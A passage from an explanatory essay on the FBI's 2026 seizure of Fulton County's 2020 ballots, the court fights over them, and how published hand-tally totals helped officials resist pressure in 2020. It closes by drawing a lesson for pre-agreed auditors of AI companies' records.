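By late 2025 two authorities wanted Fulton's records. In December a state judge ordered the county to give them to Georgia's State Election Board, which has a Trump-aligned majority, once the board paid the costs. The US Justice Department was suing the court clerk who stored them.

Neither case had finished when the FBI took the records. The investigation began on 5 January 2026 with a referral from Kurt Olsen, whom Trump had appointed director of election security. News From The States reports that Olsen is a former Trump campaign lawyer who tried to overturn the 2020 result, and that Trump said in Davos that month that people "will soon be prosecuted". On 28 January, agents with a search warrant removed over 600 boxes of records, including the original ballots.

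Fulton County asked a federal court to make the FBI return the 2020 ballots it had seized. The Justice Department first argued that the wrong people were suing, because the clerk, not the county's officials, had held the records (United States' *Response in Opposition to Amended Motion for Return of Property* (2026)). The clerk later joined the case. On 6 May Judge J.P. Boulee refused the request. He called parts of the affidavit "troubling", according to CBS News' *Judge denies Fulton County's request to return 2020 ballots seized by FBI*, but he did not find the "callous disregard" for the county's rights that the law required. Sneed (2026), in *Judge won’t order DOJ to return seized 2020 ballots to Fulton County*, cites a footnote in which Boulee stressed that the seizure had not interfered with running or certifying an election. He might rule differently if agents took ballots during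 a count.

The investigation has since grown. In April a grand jury subpoena demanded the names and contact details of the county's 2020 election workers, but a judge blocked it in July (FOX 5 Atlanta's *Judge blocks DOJ from getting 2020 Fulton election worker data* (2026)). That month the FBI told its field offices to assign 260 employees to the case. On 20 November agents and prosecutors questioned Richard Barron, who had run the county's 2020 election. Frankel, in *They Only Look Dead*, quotes him calling the interview an attempt to "nail somebody on a record-keeping error". Ten months after the seizure, prosecutors had charged nobody, according to Scripps News' *Georgia's Fulton County ordered to give copy of 2020 election records*.

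The county now has what the government says is a digital copy of the records. On 24 November a state judge ordered the county to give it to the State Election Board, but she suspended her order the next day while the county appealed (ABC News' *Judge halts order for Georgia's Fulton County to give 2020 election records* (2026)). Because the FBI made the copy, the county and the clerk can hardly vouch for its accuracy or completeness. The conservative site PJ Media reported in *Fulton County Had Until 5 p.m. to Turn Over Election Records* (2026) that they have declined to do so.

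The originals are therefore in the custody of an administration whose president was a candidate in the disputed election. If the FBI announced a different count, critics could reasonably ask what had happened to the ballots since January 2026. In 2020 Georgia published the hand tally's batch totals, which outsiders could compare with a new count. That check would be useful because nobody can now change the published figures, but it would be imperfect because some of them may be wrong. A witness told the FBI of 36 errors in Fulton's batch totals, and a state review had already found some of those totals inaccurate.

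### The people who acted on the counts

The counts mattered most to officials who had to certify results and judges who had to rule on claims. Raffensperger, a Republican who had supported Trump, certified Biden's win and refused to find the extra votes Trump asked for. Maricopa's mostly Republican board defended the county's result. Trump's attorney general, William Barr, said in December 2020 that his department had not found fraud on a scale that could have changed the outcome. In 2023 Fox News paid the voting-machine company Dominion $787.5 million to settle a lawsuit over false claims it had broadcast. Officials and judges might have acted the same way without a hand tally, but the tally gave them public evidence to cite when they were pressured.

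Politicians with no such duty had more freedom, and 147 Republicans in Congress voted on 6 and 7 January 2021 to reject electoral votes from at least one state that had already certified its result. By contrast, Frankel reports that prominent election deniers conceded after the November 2026 midterms and that the certification fights many people expected did not take place. Trump asked on 9 November whether anybody really believed the election was honest, but his question did not lead to a campaign like the one in 2020.

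An AI company's records would start with less public trust than Georgia's ballots, because few outsiders could inspect them and fewer would understand them. The experiments on audits suggest that a developer and its likely critics should agree on the examiners before any incident, when neither side knows whose account the records will support.
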